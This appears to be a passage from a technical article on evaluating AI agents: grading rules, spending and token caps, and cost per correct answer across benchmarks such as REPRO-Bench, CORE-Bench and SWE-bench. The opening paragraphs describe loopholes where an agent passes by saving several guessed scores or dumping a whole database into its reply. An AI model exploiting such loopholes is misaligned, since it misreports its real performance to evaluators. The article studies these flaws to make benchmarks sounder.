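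The rule must also cover runs that leave more than one candidate file, a case missing from Hu and colleagues' description of the adjustment. Suppose an agent saves k files in different folders, each with a different one of the four possible scores, and the grader passes the run if any file is right. An agent guessing at random would then pass k/4 of the time, and an agent that saved all four scores would always pass. τ-bench has a similar loophole, where an agent can pass a few tasks by copying the entire database into its reply.

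An agent that writes a fallback answer might save a dummy score in the root folder and its final verdict in a subfolder. The strict grader would then grade the dummy. The adjusted score could use the most recent file instead, which is more likely to be the agent's final answer. But this could turn a strict success into an adjusted failure, so the difference between the two scores would no longer show how many correct answers were misplaced.

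A simpler rule is for the grader to use the file in the root folder if there is one. If there isn't, it accepts a misplaced file only when that file is the only candidate or all candidates have the same score. The adjustment can then only add answers, and an agent gains nothing by saving several guesses.

Finally, researchers need to check the regrading software. Liu regraded saved runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, under several versions of its grader. In the telecom support section, a newer version misread how four files had been recorded and rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools the runs had used. The files' scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still produced a result. A similar file that the program recognised kept its original score, which helped Liu find the cause.

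Even a correct regrade can change a ranking. τ²-bench's maintainers fixed the grader for its banking section, announced the change and published scores from before and after. The fix reversed four of the 136 pairwise rankings among 17 entries and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. On the airline section, new criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks changed 77 of 800 results, some up and some down. The release notes listed those changes but included no warning that old and new scores were not comparable.

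Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that the grader scored, the grader's version, and a table of results before and after any regrade. Publishing the share of scored runs would have exposed the error on the airline leaderboard, because readers would have immediately questioned "30% accuracy, 51% graded".

### How adjusted scores lose their labels

Publishing both values doesn't ensure that later papers will distinguish them. Hu and colleagues print SWE-Agent's accuracy as "1.8 (10.7)" and explain the brackets in the caption. In their table for PaperRepro, Zhang and colleagues give only the adjusted value, without brackets.

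The choice between strict and adjusted scores has a large effect on the comparison. PaperRepro's 50 correct answers are 25 times SWE-Agent's strict total of two, but only about four times its adjusted total of 12. The adjusted total is arguably the right one for this table, because the table's definition of a valid output doesn't specify a location. But then PaperRepro's applicability rate of 100% may not be a strict rate either. The table doesn't show whether all 112 of PaperRepro's files were in the root folder, and a journal that collects files automatically would need to know that.

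Something similar could happen to the CORE-Bench Hard scores. The leaderboard lists 77.78% with "95.5% w/ manual validation" in brackets, but a reader who copies only the higher figure will compare it with automatic scores for every other agent. Liu points out that warnings on a web page don't reach people who downloaded the data earlier or found a score in someone else's paper, and recommends putting a file of known errors inside the dataset.

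Separate columns would be safer than brackets. For REPRO-Bench, the headings could be "accuracy, root folder only" and "accuracy, any folder", so anyone who copied a figure with its heading would also copy the scoring rule.

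## Experiments that change the spending cap

A published accuracy also depends on how much an agent could spend before the operator stopped it. Hu and colleagues stopped runs on REPRO-Bench at $4, and a different cap could have changed every agent's accuracy and applicability. On other benchmarks, researchers have measured the effect by giving agents more money or more tokens. The extra budget added little in 2024, but it adds a lot for many newer models.

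### Accuracy as a function of the cap

Let C be what a run would cost if nobody stopped it. Accuracy at a cap of b is the chance that a run is correct and finishes for at most b:

A(b) = P(the run is correct and C ≤ b).

Replacing "correct" with "valid" gives the applicability rate at the same cap. Raising the cap cannot lower either rate, because it only lets more runs finish.

Suppose an operator gives an agent ten tasks with a cap of $10 each. Five runs end with a correct answer, after spending $0.50, $1, $2, $5 and $8. Three end with a wrong answer, after $1, $3 and $6. The other two are still going at $10. From this one batch, the operator can work out the results at any lower cap:

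| Cap | Correct | Valid but wrong | Cut off | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | $16.50 |
| $4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | $27.50 |
| $10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | $46.50 |

This works because an agent that doesn't know its budget behaves the same way for the first $4 whether the cap is $4 or $10. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used the method for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first submitted a correct answer. If s is 1 for a run that ever did so and 0 for one that never did, and κ is the number of tokens used by then, the curve for N runs is

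S(t) = (1/N) × Σ s × 1(κ ≤ t),

where the last term is 1 if κ is at most t and 0 otherwise. Every point on the curve comes from the same runs, so a rise between two budgets means that some runs really did succeed between them.

In the example, the two runs left unfinished at the $10 cap might have succeeded at $11 or might never have succeeded, so accuracy without a cap could be between 50% and 70%. Statisticians call such data censored, and the same problem also affects studies of people. Nadgir and colleagues timed researchers reproducing papers with and without an AI agent, and estimated that the work took 2.11 times as long without one. Five of the 25 attempts without the agent reached the three-hour limit, so the true ratio is probably higher.

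An agent that is shown its budget may behave differently from the start. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a small addition to the scaffold that shows the agent, in every round, how much of its budget for each tool it has used and how much is left. This is meant to let the model adapt its strategy to the remaining budget. For example, an agent might keep exploring if it has a hundred searches left but write up what it has found if it has only five.

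When an agent's prompt states its budget, a single run at the highest cap can't show how the agent would score at lower caps, because the prompt would have been different. The operator needs a separate batch of runs for each cap, so testing caps of $1, $2, $4 and $8 could cost up to $15 per task instead of $8. The extra expense makes sense if users will also show the agent its budget, because the single-run method would measure behaviour they will never see.

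### What happens to a run at the cap

A benchmark also needs a rule for work that is unfinished when the money runs out. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, tested their agent on the 2,294 software issues in SWE-bench with a cap of $4 per issue. If a run went over the cap, the scaffold automatically submitted whatever edits the agent had made. Their counts of how runs ended cover 2,268 issues for GPT-4 Turbo and 2,004 for Claude 3 Opus:

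| How the run ended | GPT-4 Turbo: runs | GPT-4 Turbo: solved | Claude 3 Opus: runs | Claude 3 Opus: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent submitted its edits | 1,589 | 266 | 882 | 206 |
| Cut off, with edits to submit | 630 | 20 | 1,048 | 35 |
| Cut off, with nothing to submit | 48 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Stopped after too many malformed replies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With GPT-4 Turbo, 30% of the counted runs reached the cap. With Claude 3 Opus, 56% did.

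Automatically submitting unfinished work from cut-off runs raised applicability, the share of runs with a patch to grade, much more than it raised accuracy. If every run that the agent ended itself contained a patch, GPT-4 Turbo's applicability was about 98% and would have been 70% without automatic submission. Its accuracy would have fallen only from 12.5% to 11.6%, because 20 of the 678 cut-off runs had solved the issue. For Claude 3 Opus, applicability would have dropped from 96% to 44%, and the number of solved issues from 241 to 206.

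A low cap can therefore reduce applicability sharply on one benchmark and hardly at all on another, even if agents run out of money equally often on both. Automatic submission, like a fallback answer on REPRO-Bench, leaves more to grade but lowers conditional accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo's conditional accuracy was 16.7% on the patches the agent chose to submit, but 12.9% with automatic submissions included.

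Grading unfinished work also means accuracy can fall when the cap rises, because an agent with money left may replace a right answer with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues avoided this by crediting each run with its best submission. When they counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models sometimes reached a good answer and then moved away from it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software issues, the rates didn't change. A user normally receives the last version, so a curve based on the best one can be too optimistic.

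### Cheap successes and expensive failures

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues tested how much CORE-Bench's $4 spending cap had limited agents by running CORE-Agent with a $10 cap on the hard tasks from the 45 papers they had used to develop the agent. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26% to 31%, a gain of about two tasks, while GPT-4o-mini's didn't change.

They attributed the small gain to agents repeating failed attempts. With GPT-4o, successful runs cost an average of $0.54 and failed runs $2.59. Agents that failed had often tried to install the same library repeatedly, so more money mostly paid for more such attempts.

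The ranking of the two models depended on the spending cap. At caps below about $2.50, GPT-4o-mini solved more tasks than GPT-4o. Its tokens cost less than a twentieth as much, so it could run for much longer on the same budget. GPT-4o moved ahead only when the cap was high enough for it to finish its work, and it would have ranked first in a benchmark with a $4 cap.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-bench. With GPT-4 Turbo, 93.0% of solved issues ended before the cap, compared with 69.0% of all issues. Solved runs had a mean cost of $1.59 and a median cost of $1.21, while unsolved runs had a mean cost of $2.52. Solved runs had a median length of 12 steps, and unsolved runs had a mean length of 21. This comparison of lengths exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a few long runs raise a mean more than a median. They suspected that a larger budget would not improve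 results much.

Finding that successful runs cost less than failed ones is weak evidence that a higher cap would not help much, because a cap can produce this pattern by itself. For example, suppose an agent always succeeds eventually, at costs spread evenly between $0 and $8. With a $4 cap, half of its runs succeed at an average cost of $2, and the other half count as failures that cost $4 each. The failed runs may look stuck, but doubling the cap would raise the agent's accuracy from 50% to 100%.

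SWE-Agent with GPT-4 Turbo ran out of budget on 658 issues, or 29% of the total, without solving them. The cost figures alone can't rule out that many of these runs were close to a solution, but the causes of failure are better evidence. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o categorize the unsolved runs on a 300-issue subset, and its choices matched their own in 87% of a hand-labelled sample. In 52.0% of the failures, the agent had written a fix that was wrong or too narrow, and in 23.4% it couldn't recover from a series of faulty edits. Runs that seemed to be on the right track when the budget ran out were among the remaining quarter. A higher cap could therefore improve the results somewhat, but much less than the number of cut-off runs would allow.

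An agent that gets stuck on a task may still solve it in a new run. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-Agent six times on the same subset, with a $4 cap on each attempt at an issue. A single run solved 17.9% of issues on average, but 32.7% were solved in at least one of the six runs. The scaffold's search tool also affected the solve rate. When the tool showed results one at a time, agents tended to read through all of them, which could use up the budget. Agents solved 12.0% of issues with that version, 15.7% with no special search tool, and 18.0% with the standard version, which listed the results in a short summary.

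### Larger budgets for newer models

By 2026, researchers had tested much larger budgets, usually counted in tokens rather than dollars. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports experiments with the security company Irregular. According to AISI, extra budget rarely changed results before November 2025, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Models released since then could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed.

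AISI let its agents use 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add a little over five points, but the last would take an additional 25 million tokens.

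McFadyen and colleagues checked whether other kinds of work show the same pattern. They gave six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, ten attempts at each task on five benchmarks outside security. The table compares their budgets with the largest ones that published evaluations typically use:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
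| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a budget over 600 times the usual one barely changed any model's score.

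The small gains on the two software benchmarks partly reflect the starting budget. Some published evaluations of SWE-Bench Pro allow only about 0.5 million tokens, far below the 16 million in the table. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. Both findings can be true because results improve steeply with budget at first, then barely at all once the budget is large. Any claim about whether a larger budget helps should therefore include the starting budget.

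McFadyen and colleagues also measured how fast each curve was still rising at the largest budget they tested:

growth at the cap = [score at the cap − score at half the cap] / log₁₀(2).

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below one point counted as a plateau. All six models were still above that threshold on TerminalBench, as were all ten models on a set of 71 short security tasks. However, the threshold is low enough that three late successes in TerminalBench's 860 runs (86 tasks, ten runs each) can cross it. A model whose score is "still rising" may therefore have a lot of unused ability or almost none.

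Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from trial and error. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half of the runs it received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points to the score of the first submission with that feedback and 9.3 points without it. Such feedback is realistic for a programmer with a full set of tests, but not for a journal that uses an agent to judge a paper.

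On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving with more tokens. This fits the older finding that stuck agents stay stuck, since agents from 2024 may have been unable to make use of a longer run. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in the analysis and were more consistent on all but HealthBench, but they used fewer tokens per solved task on only four.

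Task length explains much of the rest. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. On AISI's short security tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, from roughly two hours to 14.

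If tokens were the only obstacle, a budget 20 times larger should let agents complete tasks about 20 times as long. The horizon grew about sevenfold, so the small budget explains a large share of the failures but probably not all of them. Some runs still get stuck, like the 14 on the corrected CORE-Bench that Nadgir and colleagues traced to repeated failed repairs.

A test from December 2026 is the clearest recent case of a budget deciding the result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built with no deliberate way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), it succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the quickest cost an estimated $50. AISI had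 turned off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start.

With a cap of $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate would have been about 50% instead of 100%. With the $4 cap used for CORE-Bench, it would almost certainly have been zero, and the test would have shown no difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Choosing a cap by purpose

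A low cap is reasonable when the aim is to compare many agents at a price a university group can afford. At $4 per task, REPRO-Bench's 112 tasks cost at most about $448 per agent. At $168 per task, they would cost nearly $19,000. The comparison is fair in that every agent gets the same budget, but the result applies only to that budget, as the reversal between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini shows. The operator should therefore publish the cap and the number of runs that reached it. AISI recommends reporting limits on tokens, turns, time and cost for the same reason, and notes that not all organisations do.

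An operator can cheaply estimate how much a low cap reduces measured accuracy by saving the state of each cut-off run and continuing a random sample of them with more money. Suppose that 30% of runs reach a $4 cap, and that two of 20 sampled runs succeed by the time they have spent $20. Accuracy at $20 is then about three percentage points higher than at $4. The 95% interval for the gain is wide, from about one point to nine, but it would rule out gains as large as those on some security tasks.

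How models compare also depends on whether the cap is set in dollars or tokens. A 100-million-token run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A dollar cap favours cheaper models because it lets them use more tokens, while a token cap ignores price. Someone choosing a service needs the comparison in dollars, but tokens are better for studying how models improve over time because price changes don't affect them.

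A buyer should set the cap by what a correct answer is worth. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes) at a range of caps. This figure is high at very low caps, where few runs finish. As the cap increases, it falls, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to runs that will never succeed. AISI proposes looking for the cap where the cost per success is lowest.

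That is the best cap for a buyer with a fixed sum of money and more tasks than it can pay for. A buyer with a fixed list of tasks may want to spend more. In the ten-task example, raising the cap from $2 to $10 increases the cost per success from $5.50 to $9.30, but it also yields two more correct answers for another $30, or $15 each. If a correct answer is worth $20 and a wrong one does no harm, the $10 cap is the better choice.

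The same calculation suggests that a $10 cap would have been too high for most uses of CORE-Agent in 2024. If the average costs Siegel and colleagues report come from runs with the $4 cap, each correct answer at that cap cost about $7.70, and at most 21 of the 33 failed runs reached the cap. Giving those runs another $6 each would have cost up to $126 for two more correct answers, or up to $63 per answer. Restarting some of the failed runs might have been cheaper.

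For a dangerous capability, the cap should depend on what a determined attacker could spend, which may be far more than an evaluator would normally pay. A low score with a small budget is poor evidence that a model is safe. Large token budgets are also less expensive than they sound. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 per run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model, which is little to spend to reduce the risk of wrongly concluding that a model can't carry out an attack.

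Results at small budgets are still worth publishing. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets indicate what well-funded groups could do, while those at small budgets indicate how many other people could do it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 is in some ways more worrying than a perfect success rate, because so many people could afford it.

Evaluators can't easily tell when a budget is large enough. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as the budget grows. But a flat curve can be misleading. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 20 million and counted only complete successes would have seen a flat line at zero. AISI also scores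 the test by how many of its 32 steps a model completes, so it can see progress long before the first complete success.

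## Cost records from leaderboards: average cost per task and per correct answer

Two agents with the same cost cap can spend very different amounts. Some leaderboards publish each agent's spending next to its accuracy, so readers can work out the cost per correct answer. The agent with the lowest cost per correct answer is often not the most accurate. Costs are easy to misread because they also depend on token prices, caching and a small number of very long runs.

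### Buying accuracy with repetition

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2025) that every agent evaluation should control for cost. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an agent can often raise its accuracy just by calling the model more times. A leaderboard that ranks agents only by accuracy therefore gives developers a reason to add calls regardless of cost.

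Their evidence came from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They ran each agent five times and found that simple baselines, which called a model repeatedly, could outperform complex agents at a much lower cost. The result is now mostly of historical interest because HumanEval is too easy to distinguish current agents, but the argument still applies wherever an agent can retry a task.

Suppose that each attempt costs c and is correct with probability p, and that a program can recognise a correct answer, as tests often can for code. An agent that stops at its first success, or after k attempts, has

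accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)^k

average cost = c × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / p.

If p is 60% and c is $1, allowing five attempts instead of one raises accuracy from 60% to 99% and the average cost from $1 to $1.65. Dividing the second formula by the first gives c / p, so a correct answer costs $1.67 in both cases. The extra accuracy is useful to anyone who has such tests, but it comes from retrying rather than from a better agent.

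Repeated attempts are worse value when the agent can't solve some of the tasks. If an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, allowing up to five attempts per task leaves its accuracy at 50% but raises the average cost per task from $1 to $3 and the cost per correct answer from $2 to $6.

### The Pareto frontier

A plot of accuracy against cost shows these trade-offs. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Agents off the frontier are poor choices for anyone who cares only about accuracy and cost.

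The Holistic Agent Leaderboard uses a stricter, convex version, which also rules out agents that a mixture of two others can beat. Suppose a user sends a random share w of tasks to agent 2 and the rest to agent 1. The expected results are

cost = (1 − w) × c₁ + w × c₂

accuracy = (1 − w) × a₁ + w × a₂.

The weights are the same in both lines, so every mixture of the two agents lies on the straight line between them. An agent below that line is worse value than a mixture.

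On CORE-Bench Hard, for example, GPT-5 in the CORE-Agent scaffold solved 12 of 45 tasks for $31.76, and no cheaper agent on the leaderboard solved as many. But DeepSeek V3.1 solved nine for $12.55, and o4-mini solved 16 for $45.37. Sending 59% of tasks to o4-mini and the rest to DeepSeek would cost the same as GPT-5 and solve about 13 on average, so GPT-5 is off the convex frontier. This one-task difference could easily be luck, but the same method works for larger gaps.

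Random mixing requires no knowledge of which tasks are hard. A user who can predict that may do better than the straight line by sending each task to the agent more likely to solve it. Mixing reaches the line only on average, so a user with a single task has to pick one agent.

Kapoor and colleagues also include the option of running no agent, with zero accuracy at zero cost. The slope of the line from that point to an agent is its accuracy divided by its cost, so the first agent on the convex frontier always has the lowest cost per correct answer. These are the five agents on the frontier for CORE-Bench Hard:

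| Model and scaffold | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per correct answer | Cost per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (high effort), generalist | 4 | $2.05 | $0.51 | $0.51 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, CORE-Agent | 9 | $12.55 | $1.39 | $2.10 |
| o4-mini (high effort), generalist | 16 | $45.37 | $2.84 | $4.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high effort), generalist | 17 | $66.15 | $3.89 | $20.78 |
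| Claude Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent | 23 | $412.42 | $17.93 | $57.71 |

The last column compares each agent with the one above it, which is more useful for someone deciding whether to move to a better agent. Opus 4.1 cost an average of $17.93 per correct answer, but it got six more answers right than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an additional cost of nearly $58 each.

Developers can also use the frontier as a design target. *AI Agents That Matter* describes a test on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents. DSPy, a framework for building prompts, included up to eight worked examples in each prompt. A modified version chose the number of examples based on both accuracy and cost, which cut the cost substantially while accuracy held steady.

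### What the leaderboard's costs show

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues calculated token costs using prices from 24 September 2025.

The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard. On AssistantBench, Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort cost $780 and scored 13.8%, while OpenAI's o3 cost $15 and scored 38.8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, for seven benchmarks, but a very cheap model can be on the frontier with a low score because nothing else is available at that price.

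Agents with similar scores can also have very different costs. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out 300 tasks on live websites, GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold scored 42.3% for $171. Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40.0% for $1,577, about nine times as much.

That comparison changes the model and the scaffold at once, but the leaderboard also has the other two combinations:

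| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3%, $171 | 32.0%, $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7%, $246 | 40.0%, $1,577 |

Moving from SeeAct to Browser-Use multiplied the cost by 4.3 with GPT-5 and by 6.4 with Sonnet 4. Within SeeAct, Sonnet 4 cost only 1.4 times as much as GPT-5. Most of the ninefold difference between SeeAct with GPT-5 and Browser-Use with Sonnet 4 therefore came from the scaffold.

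A specialised scaffold can be worth its higher cost. Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds built for a specific benchmark with a generalist scaffold. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the specialised scaffolds were more accurate in nine of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

Higher reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model write more intermediate reasoning before it acts, improved accuracy less reliably. In 21 of 36 comparisons, it led to equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. Most of the results also came from single runs, because repeating them would have cost too much. If higher effort made no difference, about half of the comparisons would still go against it by chance. The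 results are therefore stronger evidence that the benefit was inconsistent than that higher effort reduced accuracy.

Newer models seem to make better use of higher effort settings. On ShellBench, which Koc and colleagues ran in November and December 2026, 18 of 19 models passed more often at their highest effort setting than at their lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass rate rose from 50.5% to 66.4%. In most cases, a model made about 1,500 attempts per setting, so these averages are much less noisy than the leaderboard's single runs.

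Cost can still distinguish agents that have the same accuracy. On the corrected CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found in June 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4% (38 of 39 tasks), but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

Two models near the top of ShellBench also differ much more in cost than in pass rate. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts at an estimated $1.10 each, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at $0.19. Astra's extra 1.1 points cost $0.91 per attempt, or roughly $83 for each additional pass. Astra's cost also varied by scaffold. It was $0.60 per attempt in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, although its pass rate was three points higher in Pi.

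### Cost per correct answer on REPRO-Bench

Dividing an agent's average cost per task by its accuracy gives its cost per correct answer, failed runs included. The REPRO-Bench and PaperRepro tables contain both figures:

| Agent | Average cost per task | Correct answers | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperRepro | $1.93 | 50 | $4.32 |
| CORE-Agent | $2.00 | 24 | $9.33 |
| AutoGPT | $2.03 | 23 | $9.89 |
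| SWE-Agent, adjusted | $1.20 | 12 | $11.20 |
| SWE-Agent, strict | $1.20 | 2 | $67.20 |

SWE-Agent cost the least per task but the most per correct answer, even when misplaced files count. Its strict figure of $67.20 is unstable because it comes from only two successes, and a third would have lowered it to $44.80. The difference between AutoGPT and CORE-Agent is too small to mean much, since one more correct answer would have lowered AutoGPT's figure to $9.47.

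PaperRepro's figure may be too low because it seems to have had two attempts at each task. If the $1.93 covers only one attempt, the two together cost $3.86 per task, or $8.65 per correct answer. A single attempt would cost less per task but also produce fewer correct answers. The two runs together solved 50 tasks, so they averaged at least 25 each, which means a single attempt also costs at most $8.65 per correct answer. PaperRepro was probably still the cheapest of the four, but perhaps only slightly.

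Hu and colleagues didn't publish REPRO-Agent's cost. It gave 41 correct answers, so its cost per correct answer would be lower than CORE-Agent's if it averaged less than $3.42 per task.

Cost per correct answer is less informative on benchmarks where guesses often succeed. An agent that always answered 4 would get 48 papers right at a cost per correct answer close to zero. It would also push every agent in the table except PaperRepro off the Pareto frontier. PaperRepro got two more papers right than this agent would, at an extra cost of about $108 each.

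*AutomationBench* is one of these. Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, tested agents on business tasks that span several applications, such as rescheduling a meeting and posting a summary. Their leaderboard gives the average cost beside each score, from which the last column follows:

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (maximum effort) | 9.9% | $1.80 | $18.18 |
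| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high effort) | 9.6% | $0.54 | $5.63 |
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 7.6% | $1.93 | $25.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (maximum effort) | 5.3% | $1.81 | $34.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | $0.18 | $12.00 |

Haiku cost a third as much as Gemini per task but more than twice as much per correct answer. Ranking the models by cost per task would have put Haiku first.

Cost per correct answer also doesn't show whether two agents solve the same tasks. Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. Running both would cost $2.34 per task and solve about 16.6% of tasks, or $14.08 per correct answer, if someone could tell which result was right. That is much more than Gemini costs alone, but a business that needs more tasks done may prefer it.

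### How an average hides expensive runs

Suppose 90 of 100 runs cost $1 each and the other ten cost $21. The average is $3, although no run cost close to that. A $4 cap would stop only the ten expensive runs and reduce the average to $1.30.

If 50 of the cheap runs and five of the expensive ones end in a correct answer, the cap also lowers the cost per correct answer from $5.45 to $2.60. The agent looks much more efficient, but it gives five fewer correct answers. The cap saves $34 for each correct answer lost, so it is worthwhile if those answers were worth less than that.

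The REPRO-Bench averages of $1.20 to $2.03 therefore reflect a $4 cap and can't be used to predict what the same agents would spend without one. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Opus 4.1 averaged $9.16 per task on CORE-Bench Hard, which would have been impossible under the $4 cap that Siegel and colleagues originally used.

Researchers can also lower an average cost by accident. For one agent in their CORE-Bench study, Nadgir and colleagues excluded two timed-out tasks from the average because the software hadn't recorded their usage. Runs that time out tend to be long, so that agent's true average was probably higher.

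Yang and colleagues show how cost differences between agents can vary across tasks. They compared coding agents that had their usual tools with versions that could act only by running code. On 100 SWE-bench tasks, the restricted version of Claude Code cost 14.4% more on average but was cheaper on 44 of them. It cost at least 10 cents more on a quarter of the 100 tasks, and $2.33 more on one. When they kept only the 49 tasks that every version usually solved, the average difference shrank to 4.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that much of the extra money went on runs that failed.

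A median and a 90th percentile would show this kind of spread, and separate averages for successful and failed runs would show how much of the total cost went to failures.

### Why dollar figures drift

The dollar cost of a run can change even if the agent does exactly the same thing. Kapoor and colleagues point out that o3's price fell by 80% after its release. In their AssistantBench results, o3's runs cost $15.15 at the lower price, and it beat GPT-5, which scored 35.2% for $41.69, on both accuracy and cost. At the original price, the same o3 runs would have cost about $76, and GPT-5 would have been on the frontier of accuracy and cost.

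Price changes also alter how many tokens a cost cap buys. At the leaderboard's September 2025 prices, $4 bought about 267,000 input tokens of Claude Opus 4.1 or 40 million of Gemini 2.0 Flash. By autumn 2026, $4 bought a million input tokens of Claude Opus 5.5. If a benchmark keeps its cap at $4 for several years, agents gradually get a larger token budget.

List prices predict the cost of a task poorly because models differ in how many tokens they produce. Anthropic charges less per token for its Sonnet models than for its Opus models, but on AutomationBench, Sonnet 4.6 produced so many more tokens than Opus 4.7 that it cost more per task at every effort level. Higher effort can also reduce cost. On AssistantBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs cost $56 without extended reasoning and $16 with high effort.

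Caching also makes costs harder to compare. SWE-Agent uses caching, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard calculated its costs with all input at full price, so the listed costs for SWE-Agent are too high. Correcting them could move some SWE-Agent entries onto the frontier. Nadgir and colleagues found that CORE-Agent didn't cache at all, while some agents in Codex cached heavily. Part of the difference in their dollar costs therefore comes from the scaffold's use of the cache rather than the amount of work.

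Even the provider's bill can depend on earlier runs. An agent's first request may cost less because an earlier run sent the same standard instructions and the provider cached them. Yang and colleagues searched the documentation for Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs and coding agents and found no setting that forces a request to ignore the cache. If researchers test agent A before agent B, the order can affect which one looks cheaper.

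They calculated costs from token counts and adjusted for the cache. They found the median number of tokens that each version's first request read from the cache, then treated any run that read fewer as if it had read that many. This gives every run the same discount on the standard instructions. Two large savings, of 24.6% and 19.9%, remained significant when they ignored caching. A third, of 6.7%, depended on the method, so they didn't treat it as reliable.

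### Tokens, dollars or both

Token counts don't change when prices do, so they are the better measure of whether agents are getting more efficient over time. Anyone can later convert them into dollars at new prices. Kapoor and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens for three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollar cost for only one. It often used few tokens for its accuracy, but each token was expensive.

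However, token counts are hard to compare across models, because a large model needs more computing per token than a small one and models divide text into tokens differently. A single total is especially hard to interpret for agents, because most of it is usually the same conversation history sent repeatedly. Nadgir and colleagues add input, cached and output tokens together, so an agent that takes many short steps can look wasteful even if caching makes those steps cheap.

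*AI Agents That Matter* separates model evaluation, which helps researchers improve models, from downstream evaluation, which helps developers choose a model for a product. It argues that downstream evaluation should use dollar costs, which are what a buyer pays, and not a proxy such as a model's number of parameters. Shepard and Salimans decided against running time as an alternative because providers' rate limits make times hard to compare. Times on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are also hard to compare, because running hundreds of tasks in parallel can slow them down.

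The best record has both, with enough detail to recalculate the cost:

cost = Σ (tokens in category i × price of category i),

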